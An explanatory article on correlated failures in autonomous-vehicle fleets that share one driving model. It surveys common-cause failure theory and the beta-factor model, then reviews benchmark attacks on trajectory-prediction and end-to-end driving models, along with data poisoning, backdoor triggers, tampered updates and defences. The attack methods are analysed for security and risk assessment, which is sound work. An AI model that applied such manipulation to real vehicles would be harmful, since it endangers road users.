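# Attacks on a shared driving model that make many autonomous vehicles fail at once

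## How one model comes to drive a whole fleet

An autonomous vehicle's software reads its sensors, works out what is nearby and picks a path. A company that runs such vehicles as taxis normally installs the same software in all of them, because one system is cheaper to train, test and repair than many. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is the largest American example. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

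A fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it. When several units fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. This happened by accident in December 2023, when two Waymo cars in Phoenix struck the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. The security question is whether an attacker could deliberately cause such a failure in many cars at once by tampering with what the cars sense, the data behind their software, the software itself or the servers they depend on.

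### From the sensors to the brakes

An autonomous car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a freeway when another car, slightly ahead in the lane to its left, starts to drift into its lane. Perception, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, detects the other car and tracks its position. Trajectory prediction, the software that forecasts where nearby road users will move over the next few seconds, predicts that the other car will cross the path ahead. The planner, which chooses the autonomous car's own path from the perceived scene and the predictions, then slows the autonomous car to leave a gap.

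The prediction stage uses little information. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes models whose main input is each road user's positions over the past few seconds, as estimated by the perception stage. With one of the paper's datasets, the models take six past positions at half-second intervals and predict six future positions, repeating the calculation at every new frame. Some models also use a map or the direction a vehicle faces.

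The prediction model can forecast a lane change that never happens, making the planner brake unnecessarily, even when perception reports the other car's position correctly. Zhang and colleagues showed this in simulation by slightly altering the path of a car that was driving straight on alongside. The sideways error of the forecast rose from 0.18 metres to an average of 1.27 metres. Planning logic from Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, then called for braking at 12 metres per second squared, more than the software's own limit for normal driving. At that rate a car stops from 100 km/h in under two and a half seconds, and the driver behind has to brake just as hard. When the researchers retrained the model on disturbed and smoothed paths, the error fell to 0.91 metres and the unnecessary braking to 6 metres per second squared.

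The same researchers use half a lane, about 1.85 metres, as a rule of thumb for an error that probably changes the car's decision. The 1.27-metre error was smaller than that, but in this case, at least, it mattered because the forecast track crossed the car's own. A forecast could also make the opposite mistake, keeping a neighbouring vehicle in its lane when it is about to cut in, and the planner would then brake too late.

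When a car cannot continue safely, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop. This is sensible for one car, but it creates a new problem when many cars stop on the same streets.

### What end-to-end models change

Developers used to build perception, prediction and planning as separate programs, but in recent years many have merged them into what is usually called end-to-end driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the term covers very different designs. In the narrowest sense, it means a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Most systems now called end-to-end keep some internal description of the scene, such as a bird's-eye grid or a list of objects. They count as end-to-end because developers train the parts together towards one goal, a good path for the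 car. UniAD, a research system from 2023, combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network, and the planning goal shapes what the earlier parts learn.

These systems differ in whether they output forecasts of what other road users will do. Some developers use forecasting only during training, because it improves the network's internal representation of traffic, and the finished system outputs only the car's own path. Others keep the forecasts as an output while the car drives, which helps with debugging and safety monitoring but can add delay and needs extra calibration. The choice affects security because a system that doesn't output forecasts can still misjudge a nearby road user, and no on-board monitor can catch the error until it shows up in the planned path.

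According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its driving model fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for quick reactions. A second part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Separate onboard software then checks each path against physical constraints and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

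Waymo argues that rivals who rely on a single end-to-end system take more risk. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this is because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He is talking about competitors' products, so his claim should be given somewhat less weight. But Guan and colleagues raise a related concern in their academic survey, warning that a unified model can be harder to debug than a modular one and that joint training can teach it shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own motion and underusing the camera images.

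Under either design, the cars in a fleet still share software. Waymo's checking layer is presumably the same in every car of a given version, so if the model mishandles a scene in one car and the layer fails to catch the error, the same would probably happen in the others.

### From recorded drives to every car

Developers train a driving model on recorded driving. At Waymo, a program called the Critic searches the fleet's logs for poor driving, and other software labels the useful recordings. The company generates better alternatives to what the car did and uses them as training data. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings. Scenes from public streets, including any that a stranger has staged, could therefore end up in the training data if they pass selection and labelling.

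Waymo first trains a large "teacher" model that is too big to run in a car. It then trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce what the teacher does, a process called distillation, and puts the student in the car. Testing is largely done in simulation. Waymo (2026), which introduces a new simulator, describes billions of miles driven in virtual worlds, where the system handles difficult situations long before the cars meet them on public roads. The company releases the model once it finds no unreasonable risk through its safety process.

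Waymo's driver, simulator and Critic all come from one underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength because the three improve together, but it could also mean that the tests share some of the driver's blind spots. Neither of Waymo's accounts of its AI gives figures on how much these blind spots overlap.

Recall records show how fast approved software spreads through over-the-air updates, which reach vehicles by wireless network. Waymo began updating how its cars handle freeway construction zones on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new version. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, gives these dates. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of another recall record, gives a similar interval, with a release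 on 5 November 2025 and all affected vehicles repaired by 17 November. For up to two weeks, then, some cars run the old version while others run the new one, which gives the operator some time to notice a fault before the update reaches the last car.

### What the cars share, and how far a fault can reach

The model is only one of the things that cars in a fleet have in common. The full list is longer:

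- Training data. A bad example enters once, and every copy of the model has learned from it.
- Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how the model responds. Cars on the same version carry the same file.
- Maps. Waymo's cars use detailed maps as a further input beside the sensors, and the company updates them continuously. A recall letter from NHTSA records that Waymo changed the maps and tightened the weather limits on all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026.
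- Updates, and the system that distributes them.
- Servers, which assign trips, send out maps and software and collect recordings.
- Remote assistance, the human staff who answer a vehicle's questions or guide it from a distance. Waymo's response to the construction-zone fault included more of it.

The number of cars a fault can reach depends on its place in this list. The failure domain is the set of vehicles that a single fault can disable together. For the construction-zone fault, it was the 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway driving, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The two recalls of November 2026 covered both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, so the newer equipment did not form a separate failure domain. A corrupted map of one city would presumably affect only the cars there. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's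 estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. In Austin and Atlanta, customers book Waymo's cars through Uber, so the name on the app doesn't reliably show whose software is driving.

These numbers are upper limits. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, while thousands of others had the same defect.

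The limits are rising, though, as Waymo's fleet grows. The school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and the count had reached 4,488 by late November 2026. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The first target looks optimistic given the November count.

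In all these cases, the model is shared only within one company. Waymo owns every affected car, so it can count them, change them and take them off a road. In November, it took its cars off freeways across the United States after California barred them from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A supplier that sells one driving system to several manufacturers spreads any flaw in it across brands, and no single operator controls all the affected vehicles. Wayve, a British developer, is building such a system. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes it as end-to-end software for passenger cars and robotaxi fleets, backed by driving data from more than 70 countries. Other suppliers provide only part of the system. Kakao Mobility, a South Korean ride-hailing company,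 plans to run its own driving model on Kia vehicles, using Nvidia's computers, sensor design and safety-monitoring platform. A flaw in Kakao's model would affect only Kakao's fleet, but a flaw in Nvidia's platform could in principle affect other customers too. Walford gives no vehicle numbers for either arrangement, so the size of these failure domains remains unclear, unlike Waymo's.

### Where an attacker could interfere

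An attacker can interfere with the live input, the training data, the model file or update, or the server. These targets differ mainly in how many cars a single attack can affect.

Live input is whatever the sensors pick up while the car drives. An attacker can alter it, often slightly, to make the model err, without touching the software. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example, and the neighbouring car's path in the lane-change scene was one. The same input may well fool every copy of the model, but only cars that encounter it will fail. A simultaneous failure therefore requires either many cars in one place or the same altered input in many places.

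In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. The most troublesome form is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present. Without the pattern, the model drives normally and can pass its tests. The attacker corrupts the data once, before release, and the developer's own release process then installs the compromised model across the fleet.

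An attacker who can alter the model file or an update after testing doesn't need to influence training. The altered version reaches every car that accepts it, so the attack's success depends largely on what each car checks before installing it. An intruder on a server could also send false maps, routes or stop commands, or cut the cars off from remote assistance, without changing the model. The driving software would still work as its developers intended.

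Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attack requires knowledge of the model's internals, and a black-box attack works without it. In the lane-change work by Zhang and colleagues, the white-box attacker has all the model's parameters, while the black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the predictions. A bystander has even less access to a robotaxi's model, because they see only how the car behaves. An attacker with limited access can develop an attack on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Access also depends on who owns the cars. Waymo keeps its cars, so outsiders cannot buy one and take it apart. But an attacker can buy a passenger car that runs a supplier's model and study that working copy, although encryption may protect the model file.

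## Theory: when a shared flaw becomes a simultaneous failure

A shared flaw does not by itself make cars fail together. Thousands of Waymo cars had the construction-zone fault, but only seven of them drove into a work zone on 18 May 2026. Nuclear engineers have studied what else is needed for simultaneous failure since the 1970s, because power stations rely on backup systems, and backups that run the same software can fail for the same reason. They usually call this common-cause failure rather than common-mode failure.

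### Three conditions

A report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (IAEA, 2009), gives two conditions for such a failure. The same fault must exist in several components, and some event must trigger it. The failures count as concurrent if they come too close together for anyone to repair or recover the system in between. A car also has checks between a wrong model output and the brakes, so a fleet needs one more condition. Simultaneous failure then requires three things:

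- The vehicles share a weakness.
- The trigger reaches many of them at the same time.
- No independent layer catches the error.

Software is more likely than hardware to have a shared weakness. Mechanical parts wear out at different times in different machines, whereas a software defect is in every copy from release and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. According to the IAEA, that trigger may relate to time, data or hardware. A specific date would trigger the defect in every copy at once, while an unusual scene would trigger it only in the cars that encounter it.

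Whether failures count as simultaneous depends on how fast the operator can respond. The two Phoenix collisions of 2023 came minutes apart, and Waymo needed far longer than that to change the software. But an operator can respond faster than that by sending cars back to their depots or routing them around a street. If two cars stop an hour apart, they block the road at the same time only if staff take more than an hour to clear the first.

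An extra safeguard protects against a flaw only if it doesn't share that flaw. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. A number overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down as designed. The active unit then shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

Waymo's path-checking software is separate from its driving model and should block many dangerous manoeuvres. But it would probably approve a gentle, unnecessary stop, because stopping is usually legal and physically safe. Unlike an attacker who wants collisions, one who wants a mass stoppage may therefore not have to defeat the checker.

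### How many cars each manipulation reaches

An altered scene affects only the cars that pass it. The number it can hold up at once is roughly their arrival rate multiplied by the time each car stays stuck. If 12 of the fleet's cars pass each hour and each is stuck for half an hour, about six will be stuck at any moment. A larger fleet makes this worse only by sending more cars past the same spot. To reach the rest of the fleet, the attacker would need many altered scenes at once, and each one adds work and a chance of discovery.

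Poisoned data puts the weakness into every car that runs a model trained on it. Whether the cars fail together depends on the trigger. A backdoor that responds to a rare pattern is likely to pass the developer's tests, but somebody has to put that pattern in front of each car, so the attack reaches no more cars than altering a scene would. If the trigger is something common, the backdoor could affect many cars on the same day, but the developer's test cars and simulations would encounter it too, so the developer would probably notice the problem before release. How much protection this trade-off gives depends on how closely the tests match real driving conditions.

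An altered update avoids that problem because it comes after testing, and the altered software can control when it misbehaves without anything having to appear on the road. A gradual rollout still limits the attack, because the operator can halt the rollout if the fault appears early.

Cars that accept commands from the same server share a weakness even if their driving model has no flaw. A false command from that server can reach every connected car within moments, without a gradual rollout. Any independent check would have to be either in the car, where software could reject an implausible instruction, or on the server side, where a system could detect that thousands of cars are receiving the same order.

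### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits the failure rate of each unit, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The term (1 − β)λ covers failures that affect one unit alone, and βλ covers failures from a shared cause, so β is the fraction of a unit's failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that every unit fails when the shared cause occurs.

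In an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each car fails 0.0001 times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, so the expected total is 0.1 car failures an hour. If β is 1%, each car fails from the shared cause 0.000001 times an hour. The shared cause makes all the cars fail together, so the whole fleet stops at that same rate, which is once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. If β is 10%, the whole fleet stops about once in 11 years.

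| β | Cars failing alone, per hour | Time between total stoppages | Expected car failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | No shared cause | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 114 years | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 11 years | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 | 14 months | 0.1 |

The last column never changes, because one event that stops 1,000 cars adds as much to the average as 1,000 separate failures. But β changes how often cars fail together. With no shared cause, five or more of the cars would fail within the same hour only about once in 1,500 years, whereas with β at 10%, all 1,000 would do so every 11 years.

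Fleet size does not appear in βλ, so adding cars doesn't make a total stoppage rarer, and each stoppage affects more cars. Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for AI agents in finance that share one underlying model. They show that part of the risk remains however many agents there are, although their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative.

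The 1% and 10% in the example are the ends of a range that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives for sensors and for parts such as valves. Engineers set a value within the range by answering a checklist of 37 questions. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

For identical software, the true figure could be far higher. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to nuclear control software. It raises the limit on β to 0.999 to suit systems with little software diversity, because redundant components with the same software also share its defects. In the invented fleet, a β of 0.999 would mean a total stoppage every 14 months.

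That figure is too pessimistic for faults that depend on what a car sees. Shorthill and colleagues point out that identical components can operate under different conditions, so that only some fail. For instance, if half of a system is shut down for maintenance, a trigger affects only the half still running. Similarly, a flaw in how cars handle construction zones cannot cause a failure in a car that is charging at a depot. On 18 May, under 0.2% of Waymo's cars were affected.

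The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely introduced in 1977, fits better when a shared flaw disables only some of the cars. In this model, shocks arrive at random, and each shock can disable some units and spare others. The beta-factor model assumes total failure, which is about right for a bad update that breaks every car it reaches.

### From chance to choice

A failure rate per mile is also an average, so it hides clustering too. If the invented cars drive at 15 miles an hour, every row of the table gives one failure per 150,000 miles. Experience on the road would be slow to reveal the difference between the rows. In a year of continuous operation, the fleet would cover about 130 million miles, and even with β at 10%, it would have an 11 in 12 chance of avoiding a total stoppage. If it did, its record would probably look slightly better than its true long-run average, because no shared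 failure would have happened yet.

All these figures also assume that the triggering conditions occur by chance. The 114 years is the average wait for them. An attacker who knows the flaw and can create those conditions doesn't have to wait, and can choose an hour when most of the cars are on the road. The risk then depends on whether someone who wants to do harm can find the flaw and reach the cars, and the beta-factor model includes none of these factors.

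Nagaraj and Lee make the same distinction. They treat an accidental bad update as a shock whose timing nobody chose, and a deliberate attack as one in which the attacker chooses what would otherwise be left to chance. They add that a bigger fleet is a more attractive target if the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents and the cost doesn't. This applies well to a tampered update, since altering one file takes the same work for 1,000 cars as for 20,000. It applies less well to altered scenes, because the attacker has to prepare each one.

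*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) explains how an opponent can exploit a victim's model. Every model simplifies the world, so it performs badly in some cases. Those cases may be rare in ordinary use, but an opponent who understands the model can seek them out. Manheim calls this adversarial optimization.

In one of his simplified examples, the victim wants to maximize some quantity but can see only a noisy measurement of it, which is noisier in some cases than in others. The opponent knows which cases are noisier and selects them, so the victim chooses options that look good but turn out badly. The algorithm behind the lane-change attack by Zhang and colleagues similarly searched for small path changes that the prediction model handled badly.

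Two more of Manheim's failure modes apply to other points of attack on a fleet. In input spoofing and filtering, which covers data poisoning, an opponent plants false evidence in the victim's training data or hides true evidence from it. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs or relies on, as an intruder on a fleet's server or update system would. Manheim considers insecure computers a tempting target because they may take much less effort to break into than the model takes to fool. If he is right, the attack that affects the most vehicles could also be among the easiest, though his argument is conceptual and includes no measurements on vehicles.

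He also describes a failure that can happen without an opponent. Several agents each take an action that is harmless alone, but their combined effect crosses a threshold that none of them can see. Cars that each make a sensible stop could together block a district. Manheim sees some hope in formal safety rules and cites a set of them for self-driving cars. They work because the physics of keeping cars apart is well understood. But a car that has stopped in traffic may be obeying all of these rules, because they are designed to prevent collisions.

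### The monoculture argument

Farmers who plant a single crop variety risk losing the whole harvest to one disease. Computer security researchers have long applied the same reasoning to machines that run the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extend it to decisions such as hiring and lending, where many organisations may rely on the same algorithm. They accept the usual worry that these organisations will all fail together in adverse conditions, and also ask whether sharing an accurate algorithm can do harm under ordinary conditions.

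In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator, who ranks the candidates imperfectly, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's runner-up, whereas if both use evaluators, the second firm has its own independent ranking and may hire a better candidate whom the first firm wrongly passed over.

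Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two technical conditions, this fresh judgement can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. However good the evaluators are, some better algorithm exists that each firm would rationally adopt whatever the other does. Yet if both firms adopt it, their two hires are worse in total than if both had kept their evaluators.

The size of the loss was an open question until Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a limit in a more general version of the model. If each firm acts in its own interest, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve, which the three researchers regard as reassuring. The limit holds as long as every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit.

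Little of this mathematics applies to driving. The loss arises because the firms compete for the same candidates, while the cars in a fleet don't pick from a common pool. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a shared model drives worse on an ordinary day. The condition in the 2026 paper is more relevant, because an attacker tries to create the situations in which the shared source is usually wrong. The worry about correlated failure in adverse conditions applies directly to a fleet, but it is based on the earlier comparison with crops and computers rather than either proof.

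Buying or building a different model may not remove the correlation. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, tested whether separate models make mistakes on the same examples. Insurers have an interest in this because such mistakes can lead to claims that arrive together. On house-price data, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, often strongly when the models had similar designs. On images, the errors of two convolutional networks, a type common in computer vision, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model.

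Li and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a field where companies may train different models on similar data, but they did not test any driving models. They used small training sets and did not tune their models for accuracy, so the strength of the correlations may not carry over to commercial systems. Their results still suggest that writing separate software does not make two companies' cars fully independent.

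### The case for one model

A single model has safety advantages. The developer can devote all its testing to one system, and every mile that any car drives can reveal a fault that the rest share. One fix then corrects it in every vehicle. With two unrelated models, engineers would have to check whether the second had the same fault and, if so, develop and test another fix.

Suppose the operator of the invented fleet gives half its cars a second, unrelated model with the same failure rate and a β of 1%. A shared failure would then stop 500 cars about once in 57 years, instead of 1,000 cars about once in 114 years. An attacker trying to stop every car through its driving model would need a flaw in each model, unless the same attack worked on both. But if the second model had received less testing and failed twice as often, the fleet's expected failures would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 an hour,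 so passengers would face more failures every day in return for protection against a rare event.

Nuclear regulators have faced this choice for decades without settling it. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015) describes an American power station that had to add different backup systems before it could modernise its digital safety equipment, which delayed the licence considerably and made the design more complex and costly. Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody has a comprehensive measure of how much diversity is enough. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity altogether, partly because staff who maintain several kinds of equipment can make more mistakes.

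The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States points out that diversity also does little to protect against a mistake in the requirements. If the specification leaves out a kind of road closure, two teams working from it may both build cars that mishandle that kind of closure.

EPRI also recommends considering defensive design, which removes whole classes of defect or prevents the conditions that trigger them, usually without making the system more complex. An operator can apply the same idea to a fleet already on the road. In November 2026, months after its construction-zone update, Waymo recalled its cars again over closed freeway lanes. It took them off American freeways, so they could not enter a closed lane there, whichever software version they ran.

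## Benchmark experiments that alter the motion a model sees

The beta-factor model leaves out how hard it is to find and exploit a flaw in a driving model. Since 2022, researchers have studied this for trajectory prediction. They take recordings of traffic, slightly change how one vehicle moved, and measure the error in a model's forecast of that vehicle's path. The models and recordings are mostly public, so the results apply only indirectly to the private software in a commercial fleet.

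### The search for a misleading path

Suppose a recording shows a car driving near an autonomous vehicle. X is the car's path over the past few seconds, Y is the path it took next, and f is the prediction model, so f(X) is the forecast. The researchers look for a small change to the past path, δ, that makes the forecast as wrong as possible:

maximise the distance between f(X + δ) and Y

The altered path X + δ must be one a real car could drive, and no point on it may move more than a set distance, usually a metre or less. City lanes in the recordings are about 3.7 metres wide, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift by a metre and still appear to stay in it.

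A white-box attacker uses the model's internals to calculate which small change raises the error fastest, and repeats the calculation many times. A black-box attacker submits many candidate paths and keeps the ones that raise the error most.

Two measures of error are standard. Average displacement error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, averaged over the whole forecast. Final displacement error is the distance at the last position only. If the error in a forecast of six positions starts at half a metre and grows by half a metre at each step, the average error is 1.75 metres and the final error is 3 metres.

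Neither measure shows whether the autonomous car would do anything differently. A three-metre error in the prediction for a car that is pulling away may not change the plan, but a 1.27-metre error caused hard braking in the lane-change case. Some researchers therefore also use planning-aware measures, which weight each error by how much it would affect the autonomous car's plan. A more direct test is to connect the prediction model to a planner and count the collisions.

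### Attacks from 2022 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues attacked three prediction models, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on three datasets of city and highway traffic. With white-box access, they raised the average error by 167% and the final error by 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane's width on average, either sideways or along the road. Their black-box attack did about as well, which they attributed to the small number of ways a car's path can change.

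Some of those paths may have been impossible to drive. Zhang and colleagues took their limits on speed and acceleration from the datasets. But Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *AdvDO* that one of these, nuScenes, contains accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. They reran the attack on nuScenes and found that roughly one in ten altered paths turned more sharply than a car can. Under realistic limits, the attack raised the average error of AgentFormer, another prediction model, only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres, compared with 2.34 metres under the original limits.

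Cao and colleagues then built an attack that changes the acceleration and steering behind a path instead of moving its points directly. This raised AgentFormer's average error to 3.39 metres without breaking the turning limit. They report that, across their models, general error rose by more than 50% and planning-aware error by more than 37%. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the altered paths and, on average, judged that about two broke traffic rules.

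Later attacks worked with even less conspicuous driving. In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) kept acceleration within 1.8 metres per second squared in every scene, and the average error still rose by 120%. Their attacker also had white-box access. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), much of the research assumes such access, even though most driving systems are closed to outsiders.

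*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a less informed attacker, who submits paths to the model and learns only whether each one succeeds. A path succeeds if a real car could drive it and it shifts the forecast by at least 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the road. The attack worked in 76% to 81% of cases on models without a map, but in only 41% on a version of Trajectron++ that uses one. A map gives the model evidence about the road that the attacker's driving cannot change.

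Even this attacker needs more access than a bystander has, because getting the yes-or-no answer requires comparing the forecast with the car's actual path. Each search also allowed up to 1,000 attempts, which is realistic only for someone with a working copy of the model.

Error figures can overstate how badly a model predicts under attack. Suppose an attacker alters a car's approach to a left turn so much that the car can no longer make the turn. If the model then forecasts that the car will go straight on, the forecast is right, but the usual calculation counts it as an error because the original recording shows a left turn. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, avoid this by altering the past and future paths together, so that the car can still complete its manoeuvre. Prediction errors and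 collision rates still rose significantly, so the scoring problem alone does not explain the weakness.

| Study | Attacker's access | Rise in average error | Tested with a planner | Tested for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | White-box and black-box | 167% (white-box) | Yes | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | White-box | More than 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues, 2024 | White-box | 120% | No | No |
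| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Black-box | 90% to 320% | No | No |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different scenes and different limits on the altered path. They also provide little evidence about the newest prediction models. All four studies tested attacks on Trajectron++, which dates from 2020, and the 2026 study also used GRIP++, which dates from 2019.

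### From a wrong forecast to a collision

Cao and colleagues fed the attacked forecasts to two planners in 150 recorded scenes. One planner follows fixed rules and stays in the middle of the lane. The other can choose from a wider range of paths, so it can dodge traffic but can also leave the road.

The autonomous car using the rule-based planner collided in 26 scenes when it committed to a six-second plan and in 12 when it replanned every half second. With the flexible planner, replanning reduced collisions from 10 scenes to 7 and the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 43 to 23. The replanning figures are more relevant because a working autonomous car updates its plan continually.

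An attacker has to keep the forecast wrong long enough to affect several plans in a row, which is harder than spoiling one forecast. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one dataset, 54% of the deviations exceeded half a lane's width when the attack targeted a single forecast, compared with 22% when it had to distort every forecast for three seconds.

The simulation by Cao and colleagues probably overcounts some kinds of collision, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the autonomous car does. In one example, the attack makes the autonomous car stop and the car behind runs into it, though a real driver might have braked in time. Zhang and colleagues also used a driving simulator to reproduce an attack on Baidu Apollo 6.0, which is closer to a complete driving system than a research planner is.

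### Transfer between models

Transfer between models matters to an attacker who has to practise on a public model or who wants the same attack to work on several companies' cars. An attacker who can mislead one car's model doesn't need transfer to mislead the rest of that car's fleet.

Zhang and colleagues computed altered paths on each of their three models and tried them on the other two. About 90% of the transferred paths raised the error at least somewhat, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the target. Their score divides the error on the target model by the error on the model for which they built the attack:

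| Target model | Attack built on FQA | Attack built on GRIP++ | Attack built on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

The researchers suspect that Trajectron++ resisted best because it uses more features of a vehicle's motion, so an attack built on a simpler model misses some of them. But when the attacker had white-box access, Trajectron++ was no safer than the others, and its average error on the same dataset rose from 1.31 to 7.11 metres. A fleet operator whose model uses many inputs may therefore be fairly safe from attacks built on simple public models, but much less safe if attackers obtain the model itself.

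Cao and colleagues found stronger transfer between related models. They tested AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map. Attacks kept at least 77% of their effect when moved between two versions of the same model, and some of it between the two designs. Their score measures only the error the attack adds, whereas the score used by Zhang and colleagues also includes error the target model would have made anyway, so the percentages are not comparable.

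Whether an attack transfers between models may depend on their training data as well as their design. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that attacks transfer remarkably well between models trained on similar datasets. Waymo has released part of its fleet's recordings to researchers as the Waymo Open Dataset, so an attacker could practise on a model trained on data similar to the company's own. But these studies measured transfer only between research models, not to models used by Waymo or any other company.

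### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model usually receives camera images, not a list of past positions. An attacker who wants to mislead it with another car's motion has to account for how that motion appears in the images, which makes the attack harder to compute. Many researchers alter the images directly instead.

*UniAda* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on three older end-to-end systems that produce steering and acceleration commands. The attack adds one pattern, too faint for people to notice, to every camera image. The pattern doesn't depend on the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate a new one for each street. On the three systems, the attack increased the steering error by 6.6, 8.6 and 2.9 degrees more than the closest rival method did.

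Like a wrong forecast, a larger steering error doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because the car may correct itself at the next image. *AD²* (2026) criticises an earlier study for counting an attack as successful when the steering angle changed enough, without checking whether the car then broke a traffic rule. The steering figures from UniAda don't show whether the car would break a rule either.

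*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two newer end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in a simulation that showed the consequences of their driving when surrounding vehicles deliberately created dangerous situations. Both models drove notably worse than in steady traffic. In one example, both got through a scene without the hostile vehicles but had trouble when those vehicles were present. This experiment tests how the models cope with difficult driving more than whether a subtle change in motion can fool them, so its results shouldn't be compared directly with the forecast errors above.

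The models also fail often without any attacker. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulation built from real traffic scenes, UniAD drove best of the five models tested and succeeded in 47% of the drives. VAD planned the paths closest to the recorded human ones, with an average error of 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove better when the model's decisions affected the simulated traffic scene. A commercial robotaxi service could not operate with that success rate, so attacks on these models are weak evidence about the cars now on public roads.

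### Smoothing, retraining and guarantees

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of each defence, because a defence can look strong if the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. Their altered paths often changed speed abruptly, so they tried smoothing the observed paths and adding randomly disturbed paths to the training data. Together, these measures reduced the error under attack by an average of 26% according to their results, or 28% according to their introduction. They also increased the error on normal paths by 11%.

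They also built a detector for erratic acceleration, so that the system would smooth only suspicious paths. It caught 88% of the altered paths but flagged 27% of normal ones. With the detector, smoothing reduced error by 12% under attack and raised it by 6% otherwise. The detector would probably do worse against the gentler paths of Yin and colleagues, which have much less of the abrupt motion it detects.

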